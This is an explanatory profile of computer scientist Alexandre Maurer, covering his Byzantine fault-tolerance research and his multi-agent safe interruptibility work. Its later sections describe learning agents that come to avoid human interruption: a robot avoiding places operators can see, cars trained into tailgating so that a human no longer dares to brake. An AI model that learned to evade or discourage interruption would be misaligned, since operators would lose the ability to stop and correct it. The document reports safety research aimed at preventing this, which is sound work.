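# Alexandre Maurer: a computer scientist's career from Byzantine fault tolerance to AI safety research

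## Who is Alexandre Maurer, and what is documented about his career?

Alexandre Maurer is a computer scientist who studies systems that must keep working when some of their parts fail or behave maliciously. He earned his doctorate in Paris in 2014, worked at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) in Switzerland, and then moved to Mohammed VI Polytechnic University (UM6P) in Morocco. In AI safety, he is probably best known for a 2017 paper, *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, about how humans can interrupt a group of learning agents without distorting what the agents learn. He wrote it with El Mahdi El Mhamdi, Rachid Guerraoui and Hadrien Hendrikx, and it appeared at NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the main machine learning conferences.

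Few people have written about Maurer himself, so most dates in his career come from the addresses printed on his papers and from institutional web pages, and some are inferences.

### The basic ideas

A distributed system is a set of computers, called nodes, that work together by sending each other messages. A node can be a server, a phone, a sensor or a robot. In a small network every node may be able to communicate directly with every other, but in a multihop network messages between distant nodes must pass through other nodes, any of which can change the messages.

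The mildest kind of failure is a crash, where a node stops sending messages. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described the worst kind in 1982, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. In their story, several generals camped around an enemy city must agree by messenger on whether to attack, but some of them are traitors, who may send opposite orders to different colleagues. A Byzantine node is the computer equivalent of a traitor. It may behave in any way at all, including sending false or forged messages, whether the cause is a faulty memory chip or an attacker who has taken over the machine. An algorithm that withstands the worst possible behaviour also withstands anything milder.

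Maurer, Tixeuil and Défago (2014), in *Reliable Communication in a Dynamic Network in the Presence of Byzantine Faults*, show how a single Byzantine node can spread a false message. Suppose a node p wants to reach the whole network and sends out "p's message is m0", which every node copies to its neighbours. A Byzantine node on the route can pass on "p's message is m1" instead, and a distant node has no obvious way to tell which version is genuine. In their model, an adversary who knows everything picks up to k nodes to corrupt, and the correct nodes do not know which ones. But each node has a unique identifier, and a correct node always knows its current neighbours and which of them sent it a message. Much of Maurer's early work looks for reliable broadcast under conditions like these, meaning that every correct node accepts a sender's true message and no false one.

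Reinforcement learning is training in which an agent (here, a program that acts) tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. Many such agents store Q-values. A Q-value is the agent's running estimate of the total reward it can expect from an action in a given state, and the agent corrects it after every step:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′))

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward received and s′ the state that follows. The "max" term is the value of the best action from s′, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and α sets how fast the agent learns. If the old estimate was 10, the latest experience gives a value of 6 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 9.6.

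An interruption is a human operator's override that makes an agent take an imposed action instead of the one it chose. This can cause problems because the agent may keep learning while it is interrupted. For example, an operator might halt a delivery robot whenever it uses the short route past a school. The robot earns less reward on that route, so its Q-values fall, and it may end up avoiding any place the operator can see. The problem is harder with several agents, because each one also learns from how the others behave, and the others may be interrupted too.

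The last idea is training one model across many machines. Each machine uses its own share of the data to compute a small correction to the model's parameters, then sends it to a server, which combines the corrections by some aggregation rule and updates the model. If the server takes the average, a single Byzantine machine can distort the result badly, which is the same threat that Lamport and his co-authors described. For example, if nine machines send the number 1 and a tenth sends −1,000, the average is −99.1, while the median is still 1. Real updates contain millions of numbers or more, so a good rule is much harder to find than this example suggests.

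### Paris, 2012 to 2014

Maurer's documented career starts in January 2012 with *Limiting Byzantine Influence in Multihop Asynchronous Networks*, a paper with Tixeuil on broadcasting in sparsely connected networks. Both give their address as UPMC, the Pierre and Marie Curie University in Paris, and Maurer's e-mail address belongs to LIP6, its computer science laboratory. Some copies are dated 22 March 2022, which has misled automated readers, but dblp's *Alexandre Maurer*, his entry in a free computer science bibliography, places the paper in the 2012 proceedings of ICDCS, a conference on distributed computing.

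His co-author, Sébastien Tixeuil, was also his doctoral adviser. Tixeuil works on fault tolerance, groups of mobile robots and self-stabilising systems, which recover from a disturbance by themselves. His staff page at the LIP6 laboratory, *TIXEUIL Sébastien*, lists him as a full professor at Sorbonne Université, the successor of UPMC.

Maurer received his doctorate from UPMC in 2014. Grafiati's catalogue *Dissertations / Theses on the topic 'Tolérance aux fautes byzantines'* lists his thesis under its French title, *Communication fiable dans les réseaux multi-sauts en présence de fautes byzantines*, with the record number 2014PA066347. His entry in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of doctorates and their advisers, gives the English title, *Reliable communication in multihop networks despite Byzantine failures*, and lists Tixeuil as his adviser. Both records agree with dblp on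 the university and the year, but none of the three gives the exact date of the defence or the members of the jury.

According to the thesis abstract, which Grafiati reproduces in French and English, earlier methods needed dense networks, in which each node has many neighbours. Maurer wanted methods for sparse networks, such as a grid where each node has at most four neighbours. In the first part of the thesis, he accepts that a minority of correct nodes will fail to communicate reliably so that his methods can tolerate many Byzantine nodes. In the second part, he insists on reliable communication between all correct nodes, which requires the Byzantine nodes to be far enough apart. He then extends existing results to networks whose links change over time and to networks of unbounded size.

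### Lausanne

The best evidence for the move to Switzerland comes from two versions of one paper, the study of changing networks that supplied the example of the forged note. Maurer's affiliation is in Paris in the version of 11 February 2014, with a contact address at LIP6 on the place Jussieu. In the version of 16 February 2015, his affiliation is EPFL, with an EPFL e-mail address. So he moved between those dates.

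He may well have gone straight from the thesis defence to Lausanne, but the two addresses leave room for a short stay somewhere else. In 2014 he also published a paper on edge colouring with Toshimitsu Masuzawa, the only one from his doctoral years, apart from the thesis, without Tixeuil as co-author. That paper may have come out of a visit, but it could equally have come out of a conversation at a conference.

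At EPFL he worked in the laboratory of Rachid Guerraoui, and their first joint paper, *Byzantine Fireflies*, dates from 2015. Guerraoui still teaches distributed algorithms and concurrent computing at EPFL. His EPFL staff page, *Rachid Guerraoui*, lists robust machine learning among his current projects, alongside older interests such as secure distributed storage. The ACM, the main international society for computing, made him a fellow in 2012 and gave him its Barroso Award in 2025.

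El Mahdi El Mhamdi and Hadrien Hendrikx also co-wrote the 2017 paper. El Mhamdi was one of Guerraoui's doctoral students and finished in 2020, according to the same EPFL page. He became one of Maurer's regular co-authors, with papers on algorithmic discrimination, robots that must gather in one place, and distributed learning. Hendrikx appears in Maurer's publication list only in 2017, on the interruption paper and its preprint, *Can AIs learn to avoid human interruption?* He is not among the past doctoral students listed on Guerraoui's page.

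It is less clear how long Maurer stayed. His EPFL entry, *Alexandre David Olivier Maurer*, lists his co-authors and notes that he has left, but gives no dates or job title. He was probably a postdoctoral researcher, since he had just finished his doctorate.

### The move to Morocco

Maurer's publication list would fit a move to UM6P around 2020 or 2021. In those years he published two conference papers as sole author, the only items on the list without co-authors besides his thesis. In 2021 he also published a paper with a new co-author, Mohamed Lechiakh, about recommender systems (software that chooses which items, such as videos, to show a user). Five more items with Lechiakh followed by 2024. This is weaker evidence than a printed address, because people change co-authors without changing jobs, and a paper may come out a year or two after the work.

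Dblp also leaves out employers, so the list cannot supply Maurer's starting date or rank in Morocco, or confirm that he still works there.

The papers with Guerraoui do not help to date Maurer's departure from Lausanne either, because they continue until 2025. Guerraoui also has a Moroccan connection. UM6P's news item *Prof. Rachid Guerraoui shared career insights with Step up students* introduces him as a member of the university's College of Computing. The two men could therefore have kept working together through either institution, or both.

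### The publication list

As of 22 October 2025, dblp had 45 items under Maurer's name, one of them the thesis. The other 44 divide as follows.

| Years | Conference papers | Journal articles | Preprints | Most frequent co-author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2014 | 5 | 1 | 6 | Tixeuil (11 of 12 items) |
| 2015–2019 | 5 | 3 | 6 | Guerraoui (11 of 14 items) |
| 2020–2025 | 10 | 5 | 3 | Guerraoui (8 of 18 items) |

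The total is higher than the number of separate works, because many preprints are early versions of papers also on the list. For example, *On Byzantine Broadcast in Loosely Connected Networks* appears twice for 2012, as a preprint and as a conference paper.

Nearly all of Maurer's publications up to 2014 concern communication despite Byzantine nodes. His papers with Tixeuil continued to appear until 2016, well after he changed jobs, so a change of topic is not a good way to date the job change. Over the next few years his topics were much more varied, including robots that form patterns without colliding, limiting the spread of fake news, removing discrimination from algorithms and interrupting learning agents. All four items from 2018 are preprints. Two of them, on fake news and on discrimination, led to later conference or journal papers. *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, another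 of the four, has no later version under that title.

Maurer continued to work on the earlier subject. In the 2020 journal article *The Cost of Scaling a Reliable Interconnection Topology*, Guerraoui and Maurer ask how many nodes a network needs in total for n of them to stay connected with a given probability while other nodes and channels fail at random. But from 2020 on, Maurer published more on machine learning, particularly distributed training that tolerates bad participants, and more on recommender systems. The list has seven items for 2022, the most of any year, then two each for 2023 and 2024 and one for 2025, a journal article on distributed learning with Guerraoui and two others.

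The MaRDI portal, a database of mathematical research, lists *Biosequence Time–Frequency Processing: Pathogen Detection and Identification* among Maurer's papers. It is almost certainly by someone else with the same name, since its subject is unrelated to the rest of his work and dblp does not list it. The portal also dates *Byzantine Fireflies* to August 2018, three years after Guerraoui and Maurer presented it at a conference. That date would wrongly place some of his first work at EPFL after the paper on interruptions.

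## What did his doctoral research in Paris show?

Maurer's doctoral research with Tixeuil showed that most correct nodes in a sparse network can communicate reliably despite far more Byzantine nodes than the classical theory allows, as long as the Byzantine nodes are scattered rather than clustered. He and his co-authors also found the exact condition under which two nodes can communicate reliably in a network whose links change over time.

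### The classical limit

The starting point is a result that Danny Dolev published in 1982. If any k nodes of a static network may be Byzantine, and the nodes have no cryptography, reliable communication between distant nodes requires 2k + 1 paths that share no intermediate node.

When k = 1, a sensor p can reliably report "20 degrees" to a distant node q along three separate paths. The one Byzantine node is on at most one of them, so if it changes the report to "30 degrees", q still receives 20 twice and 30 once, and the majority is right. With only two paths, q would receive one 20 and one 30 and could not tell which was genuine. When k = 2, two Byzantine nodes could change two of the three reports, so q needs five paths.

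This is a problem for sparse networks. In a torus (a grid whose opposite edges are joined, so that every node has exactly four neighbours), there are at most four such paths between two nodes. Voting can therefore tolerate only one Byzantine node, however large the torus is. Tolerating ten would require every node to have at least 21 neighbours.

Digital signatures would make the problem much easier, since a receiver could check who wrote a message. Maurer and Tixeuil avoided them because small devices may lack the resources, and because someone has to set up and protect a trusted system for distributing keys. In the later work with Xavier Défago, Maurer and colleagues added the example of Heartbleed, a bug in the widely used OpenSSL library. If a bug like that breaks the cryptography, a network can still send out the patch through a second layer that doesn't use cryptography.

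### Control zones

To get round this limit, Maurer and Tixeuil settled for reliable communication between most correct nodes rather than all of them.

Their first protocol divides the network into many overlapping control zones. Each zone has a core and a border that completely surrounds it. On a grid, a core might be a square of nine nodes, with a border of 16 nodes around it. The protocol then works like a checkpoint:

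1. A message from a node outside the zone reaches the border. The border node that accepts it also sends an authorisation, which travels around the border.
2. The message crosses the core in the usual way.
3. When it reaches the border again from the inside, the border node there lets it out only if the authorisation has arrived.

If a Byzantine node in the core forges a message from p, a node outside the zone, the message cannot get out because it never entered the zone and so has no authorisation. Genuine messages pass as before.

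The protection fails if a Byzantine node is on the border, where it can issue false authorisations, so the protocol uses many zones. All nodes outside the affected cores are safe if some selection of zones has every Byzantine node in a core and no core overlapping any border. No node has to identify that selection. But a correct node that shares a core with a Byzantine node may accept its false messages, and a correct node surrounded by several Byzantine nodes may be cut off. Maurer and Tixeuil's next paper, *On Byzantine Broadcast in Loosely Connected Networks* (2012), states that a small minority of correct nodes may be fooled.

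To measure how small the minority is, they placed Byzantine nodes at random on networks of 100 × 100 nodes. They then used their theorems to find a set of nodes that would communicate reliably whatever the Byzantine nodes did, and checked whether two randomly chosen nodes were both in it. The results are therefore lower bounds. They did not simulate attacks, because nobody can program the worst possible behaviour.

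For a 0.99 probability of success, Maurer and Tixeuil's method could tolerate 50 Byzantine nodes on the grid and 80 on the torus. Explorer, an earlier protocol by Mikhail Nesterenko and Tixeuil that uses voting across separate paths, tolerated 5 and 7, and only after Maurer and Tixeuil had modified it to use four fixed paths. Zones up to three nodes wide worked best. Wider zones can contain larger clusters of Byzantine nodes but make it harder to guarantee that genuine messages get through.

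The protocol has two drawbacks. With zones up to three nodes wide, it sends 36 authorisations for every ordinary message, although each can be very short. More seriously, every node must know in advance which zones it belongs to, which is hard to arrange for, say, wireless sensors scattered over a field.

### Keeping Byzantine nodes apart

The second 2012 protocol does not need this advance knowledge. When a node receives a message from a neighbour, it waits for a second message, the trigger, before accepting the first. The trigger confirms that another node nearby has already accepted the same message, and it can travel at most H hops. A Byzantine node can therefore spread a false message only if another Byzantine node is close enough to send the trigger.

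Let D be the smallest number of hops between any two Byzantine nodes. Maurer and Tixeuil proved that no correct node ever accepts a false message if D is at least H + 2. On a torus, with H = 2, they also proved that every correct node receives the true message if D is greater than 4. The number of Byzantine nodes can grow with the size of the torus.

At D = 4, the source's immediate neighbours accept the message, but the nodes just beyond them may wait forever for a trigger. Letting triggers travel further would fix this, but it would also let two Byzantine nodes cooperate.

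An ordinary grid cannot have the same guarantee because each corner node has only two neighbours. If one of them is Byzantine, the corner node may receive two conflicting versions of a message and have no way to choose between them. The proof still works away from the edges.

The simulations were less impressive than the theorem. A grid of 500 × 500 nodes tolerated 14 Byzantine nodes, about one in 18,000, with a success probability of 0.99. Control zones had tolerated one in 200. Under their method, the whole network fails if any two Byzantine nodes are within three hops of each other. This probably explains the low tolerance, for the same reason as in the birthday problem. Fourteen nodes form 91 pairs, and each pair has about a 24 in 250,000 chance of being that close, so there is nearly a 1% chance that at least one pair is.

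In *Parameterizable Byzantine Broadcast in Loosely Connected Networks*, Maurer and Tixeuil (2013) recovered part of the loss by requiring more confirmations. In their best setting, a node accepts a message after receiving it along three separate paths, one at most one hop long and two at most three hops long. Three Byzantine nodes would have to be close together to defeat this. They compared the methods on a torus of 50 × 50 nodes, where each node had the same small probability of being Byzantine. The last column gives the corresponding average number of Byzantine nodes.

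| Method | Nodes must know their position? | Highest Byzantine rate for 0.99 success | Average number among 2,500 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple relaying, no protection | No | 0.000004 | 0.01 |
| Explorer | No | 0.00005 | 0.125 |
| Triggers | No | 0.0005 | 1.25 |
| Three paths of limited length | No | 0.002 | 5 |
| Control zones | Yes | 0.008 | 20 |

So knowing one's position still gave a fourfold advantage. They also mention another of their control-zone protocols, which tolerates a constant fraction of Byzantine nodes regardless of network size.

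The distance result, meanwhile, turned out to apply well beyond the torus. A planar graph is a network that one can draw on paper without any links crossing, so that the links divide the page into polygons. Maurer and Tixeuil (2013), in *On Byzantine Broadcast in Planar Graphs*, considered planar graphs of connectivity 4, meaning that nobody can split the network by removing fewer than four nodes. If Z is the largest number of edges of any polygon, every correct node receives the true message whenever

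D > Z.

With squares, Z is 4, which gives the same figure as on the torus. They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee success for this whole class of networks when D is only equal to Z. In their counterexample, two correct and two Byzantine nodes separate the source from part of the network. The nodes on the far side receive two versions of the message with equal support and cannot determine which is correct. D > Z is sufficient but not necessary, since a particular network may work with Byzantine nodes that are closer together. They left the exact condition open.

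The planar protocol also uses much less memory than earlier protocols, because a node keeps only the latest message from each neighbour. Earlier protocols stored every version of a message that arrived, so a Byzantine node could fill a neighbour's memory by sending all possible false versions.

All these results depend on where the Byzantine nodes are. That is reasonable for random failures, or for peer-to-peer networks that give each newcomer a random position. It is much less reassuring against an attacker who can choose which machines to take over, because the attacker would pick two next to each other.

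### Networks that change over time

In his work with Défago, then at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, Maurer returned to the harsher assumption that an adversary may choose any k nodes. This time the links come and go, as they do between phones that people carry around. A message can wait at a node for the next link, so whether a path exists depends on the order in which links appear.

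Dolev's limit relies on Menger's theorem, which holds that the number of separate paths between two nodes equals the smallest number of nodes whose removal disconnects them. The theorem fails in changing networks. Maurer and colleagues give an example with three possible routes from p to q: one through a and c, one through c and b, and one through a and b. Any two routes share a node, so no two are separate. Yet an attacker has to remove two nodes to disconnect p from q, because removing any single node leaves one route open.

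They therefore dropped the count of separate paths and used the dynamic cut, the smallest number of intermediate nodes whose removal leaves no route from p to q over time. If p and q meet directly, no removal can stop them and the cut counts as infinite. Their theorems are that reliable communication from p to q is possible

- without cryptography, if and only if the dynamic cut is greater than 2k;
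- with cryptography, if and only if it is greater than k.

(The introduction to their paper gives the inequality backwards.) In the example the cut is 2, so if messages carry signatures, p can reach q despite one Byzantine node, even though no two separate paths connect them. Without signatures, p cannot reliably reach q when one node is Byzantine.

To see why 2k is not enough, suppose that 2k nodes form a cut between p and q, and divide them into two groups of k. In one scenario, p sends "yes", but the first group is Byzantine and behaves as if p had sent "no". In the other, p sends "no", but the second group is Byzantine and behaves as if p had sent "yes". All information about p reaches q through these nodes, so q receives the same messages in both scenarios and must be wrong in one of them.

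For the other direction, they give an algorithm in which each message carries a list of the nodes it has visited. q accepts a message once it has arrived by a set of routes that no k nodes could cut, so at least one of those routes must be free of Byzantine nodes. If the full cut is greater than 2k, enough honest routes always remain for q to accept the message, even if the Byzantine nodes block every route that passes through them.

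They tested the conditions in three settings, each with ten participants and, for the figures below, one possible Byzantine node:

- The first used records of real contacts between people at the Infocom 2005 conference, over eight hours. At 9:15, 60% of pairs met directly within ten minutes, 80% could communicate reliably through others without cryptography, and 100% could with it.
- The second had robots moving at random on a 10 × 10 grid. Compared with waiting for the two robots to meet, relaying cut the average communication time by 38% without cryptography and 51% with it.
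- The third had people travelling at random on the Paris metro, following the real timetable. The savings were 36% and 49%.

The conference data are the most realistic, but they cover only the ten participants with the most contacts, which favours relaying. The gains also shrink as k grows. Without cryptography, relaying requires a cut larger than 2k. Ten robots leave only eight possible intermediaries, so when k is 4 the two robots have to meet.

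The condition is hard to check in practice. Tixeuil later supervised Giovanni Farina's doctoral project on this problem, which EDITE de Paris' *Tractable Reliable Communication in Dynamic Compromised Networks* presents as a continuation of the result with Défago. The newest paper in that line is Bonomi, Farina and Tixeuil's *On the Solvability of Byzantine-tolerant Reliable Communication in Dynamic Networks* (2025), which also appeared at SIROCCO 2026. They call the original condition "seminal", but point out that verifying it means solving an NP-complete problem, a type for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. The condition also covers only one sender, one receiver and one starting time.

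Bonomi and colleagues extend it to all pairs of nodes and all starting times, and identify easily recognised kinds of network that meet it. One kind has connectivity greater than 2k at every moment. A message then arrives within n − c steps, where n is the number of nodes and c the connectivity, so 20 nodes with connectivity 3 need at most 17 steps. In another kind, the links that keep reappearing forever would together form a network with connectivity greater than 2k, although this gives no time limit. They dedicate the paper to Maurer, "whose work sparked this research journey".

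### Recovering from corrupted memory

Besides Byzantine nodes, a network may face temporary faults that corrupt the memory of every correct node or leave false messages in transit. In 2014 Maurer and Tixeuil published a self-stabilising broadcast protocol, meaning one that recovers from such faults. The protocol is designed for a particular class of static networks in which the Byzantine nodes are far enough apart.

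Six years later, Maurer returned to the problem alone in *Self-Stabilizing Byzantine-Resilient Communication in Dynamic Networks*, a paper for the OPODIS 2020 conference that combined it with the dynamic-cut condition. The paper lists his address as UM6P's School of Computer Science in Ben Guerir, so he had joined the university by the time it was published.

The main idea is for each correct node to keep resending its message with a higher number each time, while the receiver counts how many different numbers support each version. False messages left over from the fault have only the limited set of numbers they started with, while the true message keeps gaining new ones and eventually has more. Byzantine nodes can make up any numbers, but their messages must still arrive by routes that k nodes cannot cut.

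For this to work, the dynamic cut must exceed 2k repeatedly, no matter what moment the count starts from. Maurer proved that exceeding it once is not enough, even with no Byzantine nodes. A node cannot distinguish a message it accepted on good evidence from one that a fault put in its memory, so it needs another chance to check. He left open how much time and memory the algorithm needs.

The 2014 paper with Toshimitsu Masuzawa is about edge colouring, a more local problem. Each link gets a colour that differs from those of the other links at the same node, so what happens far away matters little. Masuzawa had already worked on edge colouring with Tixeuil in 2007, which may be how the collaboration began.

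### The assumption of an honest sender

The main objection to the sparse-network protocols is that they assume the original sender is correct. They stop other nodes from falsifying its message, but a Byzantine sender can give different messages to different neighbours, and the correct nodes may then disagree about what it sent. Duan, Nicely and Zhang, in *Byzantine Reliable Broadcast in Sparse Networks*, argue that this falls short of the usual definition of reliable broadcast, which also requires all correct nodes to agree when the sender is dishonest. The assumption matters a lot if the nodes must act together on what they receive, but it does little harm if a sensor is reporting a temperature, since a broken sensor's reading would be wrong anyway.

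They also object to the label "cryptography-free". The protocols assume that a node always knows which neighbour sent a message, and on the internet this usually requires cryptography and some prior setup.

To address this, they built on the 2014 self-stabilising work by Maurer and Tixeuil. Nodes that receive conflicting versions of a message along separate paths send a signed alert to the others, and nodes collect these alerts until the evidence against the sender is conclusive. Because Byzantine nodes must be far apart, at most one node among the sender and those near it can be faulty. The sender must therefore be faulty if three neighbours report three different messages, or if two report one message and two report another.

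If only one neighbour reports something different, either that neighbour or the sender could be at fault. However, the differing version cannot arrive along two separate paths, so no correct node accepts it. In simulations with up to three faulty nodes, Duan and colleagues' protocol delivered between 83% and 95% of messages, against 82% for the self-stabilising protocol of Maurer and Tixeuil. However, the full guarantee of Duan and colleagues' protocol needs a synchronous network, one with a known limit on how long messages take, because nodes have to decide when to stop waiting for alerts.

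Tixeuil's group later used a different approach. *Practical Byzantine Reliable Broadcast on Partially-Connected Networks*, by Bonomi, Decouchant and colleagues, combines Dolev's method with a protocol by Gabriel Bracha that handles dishonest senders, then makes the combination more efficient. With 31 nodes, four of them Byzantine, and very short messages, these changes could cut the data sent by 25% or the delay by half. The method works without any time limit on messages, but it again requires 2k + 1 separate paths, so it does not help on a grid.

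## What did he work on at EPFL, and what did he say about AI?

At EPFL, Maurer first applied his work on Byzantine nodes to swarms. In *Byzantine Fireflies*, Guerraoui and Maurer (2015) studied how a swarm can flash in unison when some members misbehave. Each firefly sees every flash and can count simultaneous ones, but cannot tell who produced them. Earlier methods averaged the times of the flashes, so a single bad member could stop the others from synchronising by flashing often enough. Guerraoui and Maurer instead used the number of simultaneous flashes. If at most f members are Byzantine, any group of more than f simultaneous flashes must include a correct one, and the correct members can all flash again exactly one period later. This works when the correct members are in a strict majority, and no method works when they are not. *Collision-Free Pattern Formation*, which Guerraoui and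 Maurer wrote for a 2016 conference, is about robots that must move into a given pattern without coming too close to each other. If R is the radius of the smallest circle around all the starting and final positions, moving the robots one by one can take time proportional to R³. Their method cuts the pattern into thin strips and moves many robots at once, so the time grows only in proportion to R. In later work with El Mhamdi, the robots had to gather in one place.

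### Interrupting a single agent

By 2017 Maurer was also working on agents that learn. He took up a problem that Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had studied for a single agent in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). Their example is a warehouse robot that someone has to shut down and carry inside whenever it rains. This gives the robot, like the delivery robot described earlier, more reason to avoid going outside, so it may stay indoors even though its owners would rather have it fetch boxes from outside.

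Orseau and Armstrong's definition asks how the agent would behave if the interruptions stopped. Let π be the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that the agent has learned so far, and π* the best policy for a world without interruptions. V(π) is the total future reward that the agent can expect from π, starting from wherever its interrupted training has left it. The agent is safely interruptible if

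V(π*) − V(π) → 0

as training continues.

They give an example in which the agent chooses between two actions. Action b always earns a reward of 0.9. Action a earns 1 but leads to a place where the operator may interrupt, and an interrupted step earns nothing. Each reward counts half as much as the one before it. Without interruptions, always choosing a is worth 2 and always choosing b is worth 1.8. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, a is worth no more than 1.75. An agent that maximises the reward it actually gets will then switch to b and never be interrupted again, while a safely interruptible agent will keep choosing a.

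Q-learning, the update rule described earlier, passes the test if the agent explores enough. Its "max" term uses the value of the best next action, whatever the agent does next. A similar algorithm called Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent takes next, so an imposed action affects the estimate. Orseau and Armstrong fixed this by making Sarsa use the action the agent would have chosen for itself.

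If the operator always interrupted in some situation and the agent always obeyed, the agent would never learn the value of its other actions there. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent obey an interruption only with probability θ, which rises towards 1 over time, so the agent must sometimes ignore the stop button while it is learning.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, where Armstrong was a research associate, presented safe interruptibility as one part of corrigibility. A corrigible agent helps its operators correct or replace it, while a safely interruptible agent only has no incentive to prevent or cause interruptions.

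### Adam and Bob

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, shows how this can go wrong with two agents. Adam and Bob are in separate self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking, with Adam in front. The cars get a reward for going fast and a penalty for getting too close to the vehicle ahead. Without interruptions, they learn to drive fast and keep their distance.

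But Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down. He refrains only when Bob's car is right behind him, because he is afraid of a collision. The cars therefore get more reward when Bob's car follows too closely, despite the penalty, and they learn to drive that way. Later there is snow on the road and Adam needs to brake. His brake still works, but he doesn't dare use it because Bob's car is too close.

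Bob never interrupted his own car, but it learned from what happened to Adam's. Giving each car a learning algorithm that is safe for a single agent would not solve this.

Adam might also be malicious and brake in a way that teaches Bob's car to drive dangerously. El Mhamdi and colleagues call such a person a Byzantine operator. The untrustworthy participant can therefore be the human in charge, not just a computer in the network as in Maurer's earlier work.

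### A test for each learning step

Orseau and Armstrong's definition compares the agent with an optimal one. This is a poor test for several agents, because the best way for Bob's car to drive depends on how Adam's car drives, and vice versa. Requiring the agents to reach a Nash equilibrium, where none of them can gain by changing its policy alone, is also a problem, because learning algorithms often have no guarantee of reaching one, even in simple games. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore tested the individual learning steps rather than the final result.

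Under their definition, a group of m agents has dynamic safe interruptibility if two conditions hold whenever the operators interrupt and whatever actions they impose:

1. **The agents keep exploring.** A joint action is a list of one action per agent. For some sequence of θ that rises to 1, every joint action a must keep occurring in every state s. That is, for every time T there is a later time t at which the state is s and the joint action is a.
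2. **Interruptions do not change the updates.** If Q₁, …, Qₘ are the agents' current Q-values and Q′ᵢ is agent i's Q-values after the next step, then

P(Q′ᵢ | Q₁, …, Qₘ, s, a, θ) = P(Q′ᵢ | Q₁, …, Qₘ, s, a).

In the second condition, a is the action that agent i records, which may be the joint action or only its own. If you already know the Q-values, the state and that action, knowing θ must not help you predict the update.

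This test is weak enough that an agent could pass it without ever updating its Q-values, since interruptions would have no updates to change. Such an agent would never learn anything. One of the paper's NIPS 2017 reviewers asked whether the new definition implied the old one, and this example shows that it does not.

Interruptions can also still influence the outcome. They make some situations more common than others, and if the group could settle into several patterns of behaviour, interruptions may push it towards one of them. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge this, and promise only that agents will not settle on Q-values that would have been impossible without interruptions.

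### Which agents pass

Joint action learners, which see what every agent did and keep a separate Q-value for each joint action, pass if their learning rule is neutral. A rule is neutral if θ doesn't affect the update formula and, given the state, joint action and Q-values, doesn't affect the experience that goes into it. Q-learning is neutral and ordinary Sarsa is not. The proof is short because, once the joint action is fixed, the environment determines the reward and the next state in the same way whether an agent chose its action or an operator imposed it.

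The drawback is the number of Q-values. Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, joint actions in every state. Many practical systems therefore use independent learners, where each agent keeps Q-values only for its own actions, or five per state in this example.

El Mhamdi and colleagues use a simple game to prove that independent learners fail. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. The operators try to interrupt at every step, forcing the first agent to play 0 and the second to play 1. Suppose the second agent currently prefers 1 anyway and, with probability ε, explores by choosing at random between its two actions.

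When the first agent plays 0, it earns a reward only if the second one also plays 0. For this to happen, the second agent must escape interruption (probability 1 − θ), explore (probability ε) and happen to pick 0 (probability ½). The chance of a reward is therefore

(ε/2)(1 − θ).

With ε = 0.2, this is 0.1 when θ = 0 but 0.01 when θ = 0.9. The same action by the first agent is then rewarded a tenth as often, and the agent cannot detect why. A joint action learner would avoid this problem because it keeps one value for "both play 0", which always earns 1, and another for "I play 0 and the other plays 1", which always earns 0.

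The remedy is to tell every agent, after each step, whether anyone was interrupted. The agents then drop the interrupted steps from their training data. In the remaining steps, the second agent always follows its own policy, so the chance of a reward is again 0.1 for any θ below 1. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that independent learners satisfy both conditions if they have a neutral rule, enough exploration and this signal.

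Dropping data can introduce errors, as Orseau and Armstrong had warned. If a car threw out every step that ended in a skid, for example, it would learn nothing about skidding. The proof avoids this because, in the model, the decision to interrupt comes before the agents act and doesn't depend on how the step turns out.

The method can also waste a lot of data. In the game with θ = 0.9, both agents are uninterrupted in only 1% of steps. If operators interrupt each of ten agents independently 10% of the time, only about 35% of steps remain usable. One NIPS reviewer thought the method was "overly strong" and wondered whether agents could share information about the interruptions instead.

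### An error in the exploration theorem

All these positive results require the agents to explore enough. The paper's first theorem gives two ways to ensure this, but one does not work as printed.

In that version, n is the number of times the agents have been in a state, c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1, and

ε = c / n^(1/m), θ = 1 − c′ / n^(1/m).

Suppose that the operators try to interrupt everyone at every step. Some joint actions may consist entirely of actions that no agent currently prefers and no operator imposes. To try one of these, all m agents must escape interruption and explore in the same step. The chance of this is

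εᵐ(1 − θ)ᵐ = (cc′)ᵐ / n².

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65 however many terms one adds. The agents will therefore almost certainly try such a joint action only a finite number of times, but the first condition requires them to keep trying it forever. The published proof has n in the denominator where it should have n².

Orseau and Armstrong's version for one agent uses square roots, which gives a chance of cc′/n. That is enough, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Replacing the m-th root with the 2m-th root would give the same result for m agents.

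The theorem's other option, ε = c/log(t) and θ = 1 − c′/log(t), where t is the number of steps so far, is unaffected because any power of log(t) grows more slowly than t. The later theorems require only that some suitable choice exists, so they still hold. But log(t) grows so slowly that, with c′ = 1, agents would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. A smaller c′ reduces this, but also reduces exploration. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that they designed these formulas for the worst case, and that faster ones should work in practice.

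### "We could use it with the Terminator"

Two of Maurer's few recorded public statements about AI appear in *How can humans keep the upper hand on artificial intelligence?*, an EPFL press release for the NIPS conference in December 2017. He explained that groups are harder to handle than single robots because "the machines start learning from each other – especially in the case of interruptions". This fairly summarizes the example with Adam and Bob.

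In his other, much bolder statement, he said that safe interruptibility can work for any number of robots, any type of interruption and an AI system of any complexity. He added, "We could use it with the Terminator and still have the same results."

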